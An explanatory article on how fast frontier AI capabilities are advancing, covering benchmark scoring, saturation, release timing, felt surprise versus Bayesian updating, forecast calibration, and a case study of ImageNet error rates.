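# How fast frontier AI is progressing, and what surprise at new models says about it

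## What is being measured: progress, benchmarks and surprise

Progress in frontier AI is improvement in what the most capable AI models can do. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release new models several times a year and publish their test scores, which governments, investors and researchers use to judge how fast the technology is moving. Many people also judge by their own surprise. When a new model does something they did not think possible, they conclude that progress is fast, or faster than before. Whether that conclusion holds depends on what the scores measure and what the person expected beforehand.

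### Frontier models and benchmarks

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or training computing power. As the technology advances, a model can drop out of the frontier without changing. Which model is most capable can also depend on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" because the same system may answer expert-level science questions and then miscount the objects in a picture.

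A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. GPQA Diamond, for example, has multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics at PhD level, and a model's score is the share it gets right. FrontierMath contains mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. A score depends on the test conditions as well as the model, and much depends on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools or split a job into steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the best agents with minimally equipped models on SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark. In late 2024, when the difference was largest, good scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%.

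Researchers usually track progress over time by keeping a record of the best scores so far. By default, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) adds a model to the record only if it beats every earlier release. On a graph, the record steps up when a better model arrives and otherwise stays flat, so weaker releases don't show.

The staircase's shape also depends on how often companies release models. If a company improves its models steadily but releases one only every twelve months, the record is out of date for most of the year. If the company switches to monthly releases, the record stays close to what its models can do, and the staircase seems to rise faster for a while although the research is moving at the same pace. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, checks for this by drawing sloping lines between record-setting releases instead of flat steps.

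### The S-curve, the floor and the ceiling

Scores on a single benchmark tend to trace an S when plotted against time: slow at first, then steep, then flat. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the pattern with a short formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steep the curve is. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. It fails nearly every task if its capability is far lower and solves nearly every task if its capability is far higher.

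If α is 1, a model that improves from four units below the benchmark's difficulty to three units below raises its score from about 2% to 5%. The same one-unit improvement raises the score from 38% to 62% in the middle of the curve, and from 95% to 98% near the top. Someone who saw only the middle stretch would report a breakthrough, and someone who saw only the last would report that AI progress had stalled, even though capability grew by the same amount each time.

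The formula is a simplification. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures everything a model can do, and they chose the S-shape partly because scores roughly follow it in practice. Real benchmarks also rarely run from 0% to 100%. On a test with four options per question, random guessing sets a floor of about 25%. Errors in the questions or the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%, which lowers the ceiling. Epoch AI corrects for both on one of its measures by subtracting the floor from the score and dividing by the distance between floor and ceiling. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%, because it is halfway between them.

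A benchmark can miss large differences between models when they all score near the bottom or the top of its range. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. The much later o1 and o3 would probably both ace WinoGrande, an older and far easier test.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. Such a benchmark can no longer show which of those models is better. The researchers call it stagnation when the scores cluster well below that level, and a better generation of models may end it. Models can match or pass the human expert score without saturating a benchmark, because their scores may still differ clearly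 from one another.

On a test of 100 questions, chance alone could explain why one model scores 90% and another 94%, so the test cannot show that the second model is better. A test with more questions might be able to. In practice, saturation is hard to distinguish from stagnation because nobody knows exactly what the highest achievable score is. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in. By their index, 29 of 60 language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, but that count can include tests on which the leading models all have similarly low scores.

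When a benchmark saturates, researchers write a harder one. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that frontier models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark at its launch, to leave room for improvement. This is sensible, but it means the benchmark starts on the flat bottom of the S-curve. If models keep improving at all, scores will at some point rise sharply, partly because of where the designers set the difficulty. The new scores also can't be compared with the old ones, so there is no common scale for plotting a long-term trend, a problem described in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Researchers have tried to fix this with capability indices, which combine many benchmarks into one score per model, and with time horizons, which express ability as the length of task a model can complete.

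### Level, rate, acceleration and expectation

People who say that AI is "moving incredibly fast" may be making any of four separate claims: that models are very capable, that they are improving quickly, that the improvement is speeding up, or that the latest model was better than they expected. The invented scores below show the best result on four tests over three years, with a forecast made in the second year.

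| Test | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Forecast for year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 84% | 86% | 88% | 88% |
| Programming | 30% | 48% | 66% | 66% |
| Geometry | 5% | 12% | 27% | 27% |
| Law | 40% | 46% | 52% | 46% |

Models are best at translation, where they are hardly improving. They improve fastest at programming, by a constant 18 points a year. Geometry has the lowest scores and is the only test on which the gains are growing, from 7 points to 15. The only surprise is in law, where the score rose by the same amount as the year before but beat the forecast by 6 points, because the forecaster had expected a plateau.

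In the geometry row, the score rose from 5% to 12% and then from 12% to 27%, so the second gain was about twice the first in percentage points. On the S-curve formula, again with α at 1, the two gains take 0.95 and 1.00 units of capability, which are nearly equal. A rate of progress is always the change in some stated measure per unit of time, so a claim of acceleration can depend on which measure its author picked.

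Real scores raise the same problem. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that, over most of 2025, leading models raised the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, from about 5% to 25%. The best score on GPQA Diamond rose from about 75% to 85%. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is twice as large in percentage points, but it eliminated only about a fifth of the remaining errors, compared with about two fifths on GPQA Diamond.

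The most common confusion is probably between fast progress and accelerating progress. On a graph of capability against time, a steep straight line means fast progress at a constant rate, and only an upward bend means that progress is speeding up. Epoch AI tests for acceleration by checking whether a straight line or a bending curve better predicts results not yet used in the fit. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd likewise calls an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest possible signal of acceleration. A single impressive model is one point on the graph, so it can't show by itself how fast progress is or whether it is speeding up.

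### Forecast error and felt surprise

In the law row, the gap between 46% and 52% is a forecast error, meaning the difference between a prediction recorded in advance and the result. Anyone can check it later. For forecasts given as probabilities, a similar measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. Felt surprise is a person's reported reaction to a model. It needs no recorded prediction, and often the only evidence of what people expected is what they say after seeing the result.

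Psychologists usually explain surprise as a mismatch between expectation and observation, and *Novelty or Surprise?* uses this to distinguish it from novelty. A model can set a new record without surprising anyone if everybody expected it. Surprise also varies with confidence, the subject of *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*. Two people might both expect a score of 46% on the law test, one with certainty and the other thinking that anything from 35% to 60% is possible. A score of 52% should startle the first person but hardly surprise the second, even though their forecast errors are the same. Hindsight bias, the tendency to feel afterwards that one knew the outcome all along, can then make people less surprised than they should be.

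*A New Explanation for the Frog-in-the-Pan Phenomenon* proposes that people react less to gradual change than to abrupt change, because each piece of news about a gradual change differs only slightly from what they already believe. If that carries over to AI, ten small releases would surprise people less than one large release with the same total improvement.

There are nevertheless good reasons to pay attention to surprise. A benchmark covers only what its designers thought to include, while users try models on many unusual tasks and notice when one suddenly works. Users can also notice improvement after tests have saturated. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks from an unreleased model, while conceding that its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered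 gains in capability. Models also often do better on tests than in practical use, so a user who is unimpressed by a high-scoring model may be noticing a real weakness.

Impressions are hard to collect well, though. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that Anthropic, once most of its tests of autonomous work had saturated, based its judgement of the model Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the small sample and the survey's framing, and noted from its own earlier research how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Spontaneous surprise on launch day is less informative than this survey, in which staff at least answered set questions about a model they used.

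The deeper objection to using surprise as a measure is that it depends on the observer as much as on the model. Someone who last tried a chatbot two years ago will be amazed by a model that a daily user finds a modest improvement. Bengio and colleagues observe that abilities which would have seemed startling a year earlier had become minor items in product updates, and that this makes it hard to keep a calibrated view of how fast capabilities grow. If people come to expect rapid progress, surprise can fade while the rate stays high. After a run of articles about stagnation, a model exactly on trend may amaze people. Recorded forecasts are the best check on how much information surprise still carries.

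### Release dates and unreleased models

The record of best scores and the public's reactions usually follow a model's release date, not the date its developer finished it. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in early September OpenAI announced it would release Astra broadly soon, but would initially reserve the strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers. A graph by release date would show Astra's abilities arriving later than they did, and tests of the public version might miss some of them.

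Dates can also make progress look slower than it is. The UK AI Security Institute plots models by their first release, but it tested later and possibly improved versions of some older ones. This can make the early models look better than they were at launch, and the institute warns that it may be underestimating the pace of improvement as a result.

A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it would shift the whole record by a few months without changing its slope, but a changing delay distorts the slope. Suppose a laboratory finishes two models twelve months apart and holds back the first for two months and the second for six. The public sees them sixteen months apart, so the measured rate of progress is a quarter too low.

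Some models are never released. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that "Model 2" was one of them, though its staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data. In July 2025 an unreleased experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. By November 2026, unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been far more capable than the public ones, according to an Axios investigation that drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions and was relayed in Business Today's *Stop training new models*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that an Anthropic mathematician had used one of them to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier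 models inside the companies altogether.

Access to models that the public has not seen can change the measured trend. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic, including the company's progress on a capability index. According to Globaia's summary, METR's figure for the trend was higher than Anthropic's published figure, mainly because METR's data included newer models of this kind.

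## What a surprising result should change in a forecast

When a new model beats a forecast, how far to raise the next forecast depends on how much results usually vary as well as on the size of the miss. A score six points above expectations is strong evidence if results on that test rarely stray by more than a point or two, but almost worthless if they often stray by twenty. Probability theory has an exact rule for the adjustment, which depends on distinguishing how improbable a result was from how much it should change someone's mind, two things the word "surprise" blurs together.

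### Surprisal and the vague forecaster

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome. With a base-2 logarithm, it is measured in bits, so an outcome given a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one given 1/4 has 2 bits, and one given 1/1,000 has about 10 bits. Before the result is known, the forecaster can calculate the expected surprisal, or entropy, by multiplying each possible outcome's surprisal by its probability and adding the products.

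In *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares probability to a limited amount of clay. A forecaster who spreads it over every outcome can put only a little on each.

Suppose an index of AI capability rises by exactly 8 points every six months. One forecaster divides the possible gains into 16 ranges and gives each a probability of 1/16 because he doesn't know which is most likely. His surprisal is 4 bits whatever happens, so if he keeps forecasting this way, he accumulates 40 bits in five years. A second forecaster puts half her probability on the range that contains 8 each time, and accumulates 10 bits.

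Progress was perfectly steady throughout. The first forecaster's total is four times as high because he never narrowed his forecast, so his 40 bits reflect his ignorance and are not a sign of turbulent progress.

Comparing surprisal with entropy, its expected value, is more informative. If the second forecaster spreads her other half evenly over the remaining 15 ranges, her expected surprisal is about 3 bits. She keeps getting 1 bit, so she could be more confident. If the gains had kept landing in other ranges, she would have got 4.9 bits each time, and the excess over 3 would have been a reason to doubt her model. The vague forecaster can't learn anything from this comparison because he expects 4 bits and always gets 4.

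A forecaster with a vague forecast may well feel less surprised than one with a precise forecast. After every release, the vague forecaster can correctly say that the result was within the range of possibilities, without ever having predicted anything specific.

### Bayesian surprise

Television static illustrates the difference between improbability and information. Any particular pattern of random dots is extremely improbable, so every new frame has very high surprisal, yet viewers lose interest almost at once. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls this the snow-screen paradox.

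Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, proposed a measure that fits the viewers better. They define surprise as the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing the data. For a finite set of hypotheses, the formula is:

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(M | D) × log₂ [P(M | D) / P(M)]

P(M) is the probability of a hypothesis M before the data D, P(M | D) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the later beliefs from the earlier ones. If the data don't change any of the probabilities, each logarithm is zero, so the surprise is zero. Itti and Baldi named their unit of surprise the "wow", which corresponds to a doubling of one hypothesis's probability.

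In a test of the idea, eight people watched video clips while a camera tracked their eyes. About 72% of gaze shifts went to places the measure rated more surprising than average, and it predicted where people looked nearly 20% better than the next-best measure. The experiment dealt with colour, motion and flicker, so it supports the definition as an account of visual attention but doesn't show that people revise considered opinions the same way.

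Itti and Baldi's warning about outliers is useful for forecasting. They point out that a result can be very improbable under every hypothesis and still carry almost no surprise in their sense, because it doesn't help anyone choose between the hypotheses. For example, nobody could have predicted the exact wording of a chatbot's reply, but that wording may have no bearing on whether AI progress is fast.

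### A worked example with two rates of progress

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that progress on a capability index is steady, at 15 points a year, and a 30% chance that it is fast, at 30 points a year. Over half a year, the index should gain an average of 7.5 points if progress is steady and 15 if it is fast. Actual gains scatter around those averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points, because release dates vary and the index is imprecise.

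The first half-year brings a gain of 15 points. To update, the forecaster needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is at the fast rate than at the steady one. For bell curves of equal width it depends only on the gain, x:

likelihood ratio = e^((x − 11.25) / 4.8)

A gain of 15 has a ratio of about 2.2. The odds on "fast" before the result were 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 2.2 makes them 0.94, which is a probability of 0.48. Other gains would have had these effects:

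| Gain in the half-year | Likelihood ratio, fast to steady | Probability of "fast" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 points | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 9.75 points | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 11.25 points | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 15 points | 2.2 | 0.48 |
| 20 points | 6.2 | 0.73 |

So after a half-year in which the index rose at exactly the fast rate, the forecaster still thinks the steady rate is slightly more likely. Her forecast for the annual rate, averaged over the two possibilities, rises from 19.5 points to about 22, well short of the fast rate of 30. The Bayesian surprise is about 0.11 bits, compared with the 1.7 bits that conclusive proof of the fast rate would have produced. A second half-year with a gain of 15 points multiplies the odds of the fast rate by 2.2 again, which raises its probability to 0.67 and the forecast to about 25 points a year.

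A result can beat the forecast and still be evidence against the more optimistic hypothesis. Before the first result, the forecaster's average prediction was 9.75 points. A gain of 10.5, in the middle of the table, would have beaten that prediction but lowered the probability of "fast" to 0.27, because 10.5 is closer to 7.5 than to 15.

A gain of exactly 11.25 is equally likely under both rates, so it doesn't change the forecaster's probabilities for them. Yet if the index is published to two decimal places, the forecaster gave that exact figure a probability of only about 1 in 1,800, so its surprisal is about 11 bits. If gains were reported in wider ranges, the surprisal would be lower, but the Bayesian surprise would still be zero.

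How far a result should move the forecast depends heavily on the noise, meaning how much such results vary by luck. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the same gain of 15 would have raised the probability of "fast" from 0.30 to 0.91. With a standard deviation of 12, it would have raised it only to 0.34. People arguing over what a new model proves may agree about how impressive it is but disagree about the amount of noise, which hardly anyone states.

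The example also assumes that the two half-years are independent apart from the underlying rate. If a company releases a model in June that it had planned for July, some measured progress moves from the second half-year to the first. And if both results rest on the same few benchmarks, a flaw in those benchmarks affects both.

An extremely surprising result is often a reason to check the measurement and look for a hypothesis that nobody had listed. If the index rose 60 points in half a year, the formula would make "fast" nearly certain, even though 60 is more than seven standard deviations above what the fast rate predicts. Neither hypothesis would be believable. A forecaster who had given even a 1% probability to a fault in the index, such as leaked test questions or a change in scoring, would conclude that the fault was by far the best explanation.

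### Conservation of expected evidence

Before the first result, the forecaster could work out how her opinion might change. There was about a 41% chance that the gain would exceed 11.25, which would raise her probability of "fast" to 0.54 on average. There was about a 59% chance of a smaller gain, which would lower it to 0.13 on average. Weighted by their chances, these two averages come to 0.30, the probability she started with.

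This always happens. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

In discussions of rationality, the principle is called conservation of expected evidence. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, identifies it with the law of total expectation in mathematics. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities a person expects to hold later. If that average were higher, the person would already have reason to raise today's figure. The principle also implies that if an observation would count in favour of a hypothesis, its absence must count against it, if only slightly.

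Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that a rational forecaster can often predict the direction of their next change of mind, as long as the possible changes, weighted by probability, average to zero. A likely small change in one direction can balance an unlikely large change in the other. Many people think instead that the direction should never be predictable. Lewis quotes a Facebook post in which Yudkowsky mocks people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" and contrasts them with a sane person whose beliefs follow a random walk.

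The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same correction, and adds that Yudkowsky's original discussion of the principle does not contain the mistake. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith argues that someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure of becoming more confident. The expected change is still zero, because the 1% chance of a large drop in confidence balances the 99% chance of a small rise.

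His AI example concerns GPT-6, then a hypothetical model. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Their probability today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. They have an 80% chance of raising it by 8 points and a 20% chance of lowering it by 32. They can't consistently say 10% today if they fully expect a model that would move them to 50%.

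Carlsmith concludes from the same principle that nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-x chance that their probability for something will ever multiply by x. If the chance were greater, those cases alone would push the average of their possible future probabilities above today's figure. The forecaster in the worked example, who began at 0.30 for "fast", should have seen at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 0.60. A sceptic who gives a milestone a 1% chance should be at least 90% sure of never reaching 10%, which is a demanding commitment if a foreseeable demonstration would raise his estimate that far.

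### Releases and quiet periods

A forecaster's "timeline" is an estimate of when AI will reach some milestone. People who follow the field tend to shorten their timelines when an impressive model comes out. Even a calibrated person would do this, though critics sometimes take it as proof that the forecaster hadn't thought ahead.

Suppose a notable release has a 50% chance of happening in any three-month period if progress is fast and a 25% chance if it is steady. If the probability of fast progress again starts at 0.30, a release raises it to 0.46 and a quarter without one lowers it to 0.22. The rise is about twice as large as the fall, but quarters without a release are about twice as common, so the two effects cancel out on average. The forecaster should expect to shorten her timeline after a release and lengthen it after a quarter without one.

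Forecasts drift upwards when people raise them after a release but don't lower them after a quarter without one. This is an easy mistake to make, because a release brings headlines and demonstrations, while nothing prompts people to reconsider after a quiet quarter. Somebody who moves from 0.30 to 0.46 after a release and stays at 0.30 otherwise will drift upwards by about 0.05 in an average quarter, even if the world behaves exactly as he predicted. If a model comes out in February as everybody expected, only its quality relative to expectations should change a forecast.

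Forecasts for questions with a deadline tend to drift as time passes. In Lewis's example, an event that could happen at any time has a 50% chance of happening within ten months. If five months pass without it, the probability should fall to about 29%. The forecast falls every week because less time remains, though on a chart the forecaster looks slow to update. A forecast can even be likely to move away from the outcome the forecaster expects. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a boat's passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is deadly, which makes the risk of death 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign halfway down the river. The passenger will most likely see no sign and raise the estimate to 10%, while still expecting to survive.

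The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, has revised its timelines in both directions. It lengthened them at the end of December 2025, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. Three months later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their timelines more sharply in response to an estimate of AI-driven acceleration that they called very unexpected. Revising in both directions is compatible with good calibration but doesn't establish it, since someone who overreacts to everything will also move both ways.

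In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) give a way to test whether a forecaster's probabilities move too much. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty is p × (1 − p). For a question that eventually gets an answer, a rational person's total movement should on average equal their initial uncertainty. A forecaster who starts at 30% should therefore expect total movement of 0.21. Going from 30% to 60% and back adds 0.18. Doing this once is weak evidence of overreaction, but a forecaster who does it after every major release is almost certainly overreacting.

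Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. The test needs probabilities for a definite event, such as "automated coding before 2030". Augenblick and Rabin prove that no similar limit applies to how much an expected value can move, so a forecaster who publishes only a shifting expected date can't fail the test.

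In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If AI watchers are similar, they will overreact to a launch-day demonstration and underreact to a result that ought to settle the question.

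### Revisions without new evidence

Forecasters also change their minds after rethinking evidence they already had. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave further analysis of existing data points as one reason for their April revision. When a wave of forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of the changes felt like people fixing an earlier failure to update. If he is right, the extent of those changes is a poor guide to how much new evidence appeared that month.

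Carlsmith describes a related failure in himself. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but some part of him was still startled when he tried the new ones in 2023. He had the same reaction to a paper in which 25 simulated characters lived in a small virtual town and organised a party. It made him feel that he was more likely to be living in a simulation himself. Yet a year earlier he would have put a very high probability on seeing such a thing, so by his own stated beliefs the paper contained little that was new. He calls this a disagreement between head and gut.

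One remedy is to ask in advance how one would feel if the expected model were already here, and to adopt that view now. This doesn't always work. Someone afraid of flying knows he will think a crash more likely once he is on the plane, but he shouldn't raise his estimate today for that reason. Carlsmith also warns against clinging to an old number to stay consistent. In 2021 he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and he soon more than doubled it. By the 1-in-x rule, he should have thought such an increase less than 50% likely, but he suspects the first figure was wrong, in which case he was right to abandon it.

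### When surprises keep coming from the same side

New models have exceeded many people's expectations several times in a row. Whether those people should now raise their expectations depends on how they arrived at their list of surprises.

Suppose a forecaster publishes a median for each of ten benchmarks, the score that the best model should have a 50% chance of beating. An outsider thinks there is an 80% chance that her medians are sound and a 20% chance that they are consistently too low, in which case the best model has an 80% chance of beating each one. All ten scores then come in above her medians.

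If the ten results are independent, the tally is about 110 times more probable under bias, so the outsider should now be 96% sure that the forecaster is biased, and she should raise her numbers. If all ten depended on one thing, such as whether a new training method would work, she made only one bad call. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.6, and the probability of bias goes from 20% to 29%. If somebody picked the ten from a much longer list of her forecasts because models had beaten them, the tally would have been the same whether or not she was biased, and the probability stays at 20%.

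The surprises on real lists of AI surprises are usually correlated and selectively reported to some degree. Benchmark results are correlated because the same few companies train the models and a better training method raises many scores together. Selection is harder to see, because a model's unexpected success makes news and its failure to do something people expected by now generally doesn't. Few such lists include self-driving cars, which arrived years later than some enthusiasts had predicted in 2016. Hindsight bias also makes unrecorded expectations less reliable, so drawing conclusions from surprises requires forecasts recorded in advance, on questions chosen before anyone knew the answers.

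In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) uses records of his own forecasts to look for the reasons behind his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and many of his forecasts were too low for that reason alone. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise in a score from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. By his account, he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards. If he had then also raised his forecasts to allow for his past underestimates, he would have corrected the same errors twice.

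The forecaster with the two rates is in a similar position. Suppose progress really is fast and the index gains 15 points in each of three half-years. Her average predictions, revised after every result, are 9.75, then 11.1, then 12.5. All three are too low, even though she has made no mistake. Her third forecast takes account of the first two misses, and the errors get smaller. Her run of surprises is not a sign of acceleration, since the index gained the same amount every time.

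This sort of learning can be extremely slow. In *Learning About the Long Run* (2021), Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson studied professional forecasts of US interest rates and economic growth, which have erred in one direction for years at a stretch. They simulated forecasters who updated perfectly but didn't know how persistent changes in interest rates were. Those who started by assuming too little persistence made errors like the real ones and were still far from the truth after 70 years of data, while those who assumed too much made the opposite error.

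Correcting forecasts for past errors doesn't always make them more accurate. Farmer and colleagues cite a finding that including forecasters' past revisions in a forecasting model made its predictions of new data worse, even though in hindsight the revisions were correlated with the errors. The US Congressional Budget Office's growth forecasts show how this can happen. They were repeatedly too low in the 1990s and repeatedly too high after the 2008 financial crisis. Anyone who had learned from the 1990s to add a bit to the official figure would have been less accurate than the official figure after the crisis. Farmer and colleagues add that people learn patterns that repeat quickly, such as the seasons, and the problem then disappears. AI forecasters have had only a few years of frequent results to learn from, and the causes of progress may have changed during that time.

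Seeing others come round to one's view is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it feels. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the consensus is a well-calibrated 90%, and a bolder forecaster who says 99% every time. Nine of the events happen, and on those the consensus rises towards the bold forecaster, who seems to have been ahead. The tenth doesn't happen, and over all ten questions the bold forecaster's surprisal is 6.8 bits, against 4.7 for the consensus (lower is better). People who have always predicted faster AI progress than the average may be better forecasters, or they may resemble this one. Telling which requires a score that includes their misses.

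If a forecasting record justifies a correction, it applies only to the people who made the errors and to the kind of question they got wrong. Revenue is the one subject on which Todd may turn out to have been too optimistic for 2026. The AI Futures Project, unlike most forecasters, expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. A general rule of raising one's expectations would have made that scenario less accurate.

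## Image classification: the history of one benchmark from breakthrough to saturation

ImageNet is a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. The best program got 28.2% of the test photographs wrong in 2010 and 2.25% wrong in 2017, which left little room for improvement. AlexNet, a 2012 entry, beat its rivals by so much that nearly everyone in the field adopted its method. Researchers have since re-examined the photographs, the labels and the comparison with humans, so ImageNet is a good case for checking what we can learn about progress from falling error rates and experts' surprise.

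### The task and the scoring rule

The full ImageNet collection has about 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy where, for example, "German shepherd" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal". The project's leaders first planned to have students check the photographs, but calculated that this would take one person about 19 years of non-stop work (Li and Deng, *Where have we been?*, 2017). They instead used about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries.

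The yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, used 1,000 of the categories. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then ran them on 100,000 others whose labels the organisers kept secret. Each photograph had one official label, even if it showed several things. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give the example of a photograph that contains both a strawberry and an apple but has only the label "strawberry", which a program cannot determine from the photograph alone.

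The organisers therefore let programs give five answers for each photograph, and counted the response as correct if any of the five matched the label. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none matched. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%. The stricter top-1 measure counts only the program's first answer.

### The winning errors

The table shows the best entry each year among teams that used only the training data provided. Russakovsky and colleagues give the results up to 2014, and *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the organisers' figures for all eight years. The last column converts each step to the capability scale of the S-curve formula, with α set to 1.

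| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Share of errors removed | Capability gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | – | – | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 0.6 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 0.4 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.1 | 43% | 0.6 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 46% | 0.7 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.6 | 16% | 0.2 |
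| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% | 0.3 |

Without extra training data, AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4% in 2012, 9.8 points below the runner-up's 26.2%. The often-quoted 15.3% comes from a second version trained on additional ImageNet photographs, so using it overstates the like-for-like gap as 10.9 points.

### Whether 2012 was a break in the trend

Before 2012, the winning teams wrote formulas to describe edges, textures and colours in small patches of a photograph, then trained a fairly simple program to sort the descriptions into categories. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto, was a convolutional neural network. It passed the pixels through layers of small filters and learned from the training photographs what each filter should detect. It had 60 million adjustable numbers, and the team trained it on graphics processors,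 chips originally designed for video games.

The other 2012 entries are the strongest evidence that AlexNet was a break, because they were tested on the same photographs. The next three teams had error rates of 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%. The third was the Xerox group, which had won the year before with 25.8% on a slightly different set of categories. Without AlexNet, the winning error rate would not have improved in 2012. Luck in the choice of test photographs can't explain the gap, since Russakovsky and colleagues put AlexNet's error between 16.0% and 16.8%, and the runner-up's between 25.7% and 26.7%, at 99.9% confidence.

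The size of the break is much less clear. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by AI Impacts, measures it in years of progress at the earlier pace. The error fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points in 2012. The 2012 drop was worth about four years at the previous pace, which puts AlexNet three years ahead of schedule. AlexNet was four years ahead if progress is measured by the logarithm of the error, which counts every halving equally, and six years ahead if it is measured by 1 divided by the error. AI Impacts prefers these last two scales because cutting an error from 50% to 49% is probably much easier than halving an error of 2%. None of the three results reaches the ten-year mark that AI Impacts was looking for in its wider search for sudden jumps in technology.

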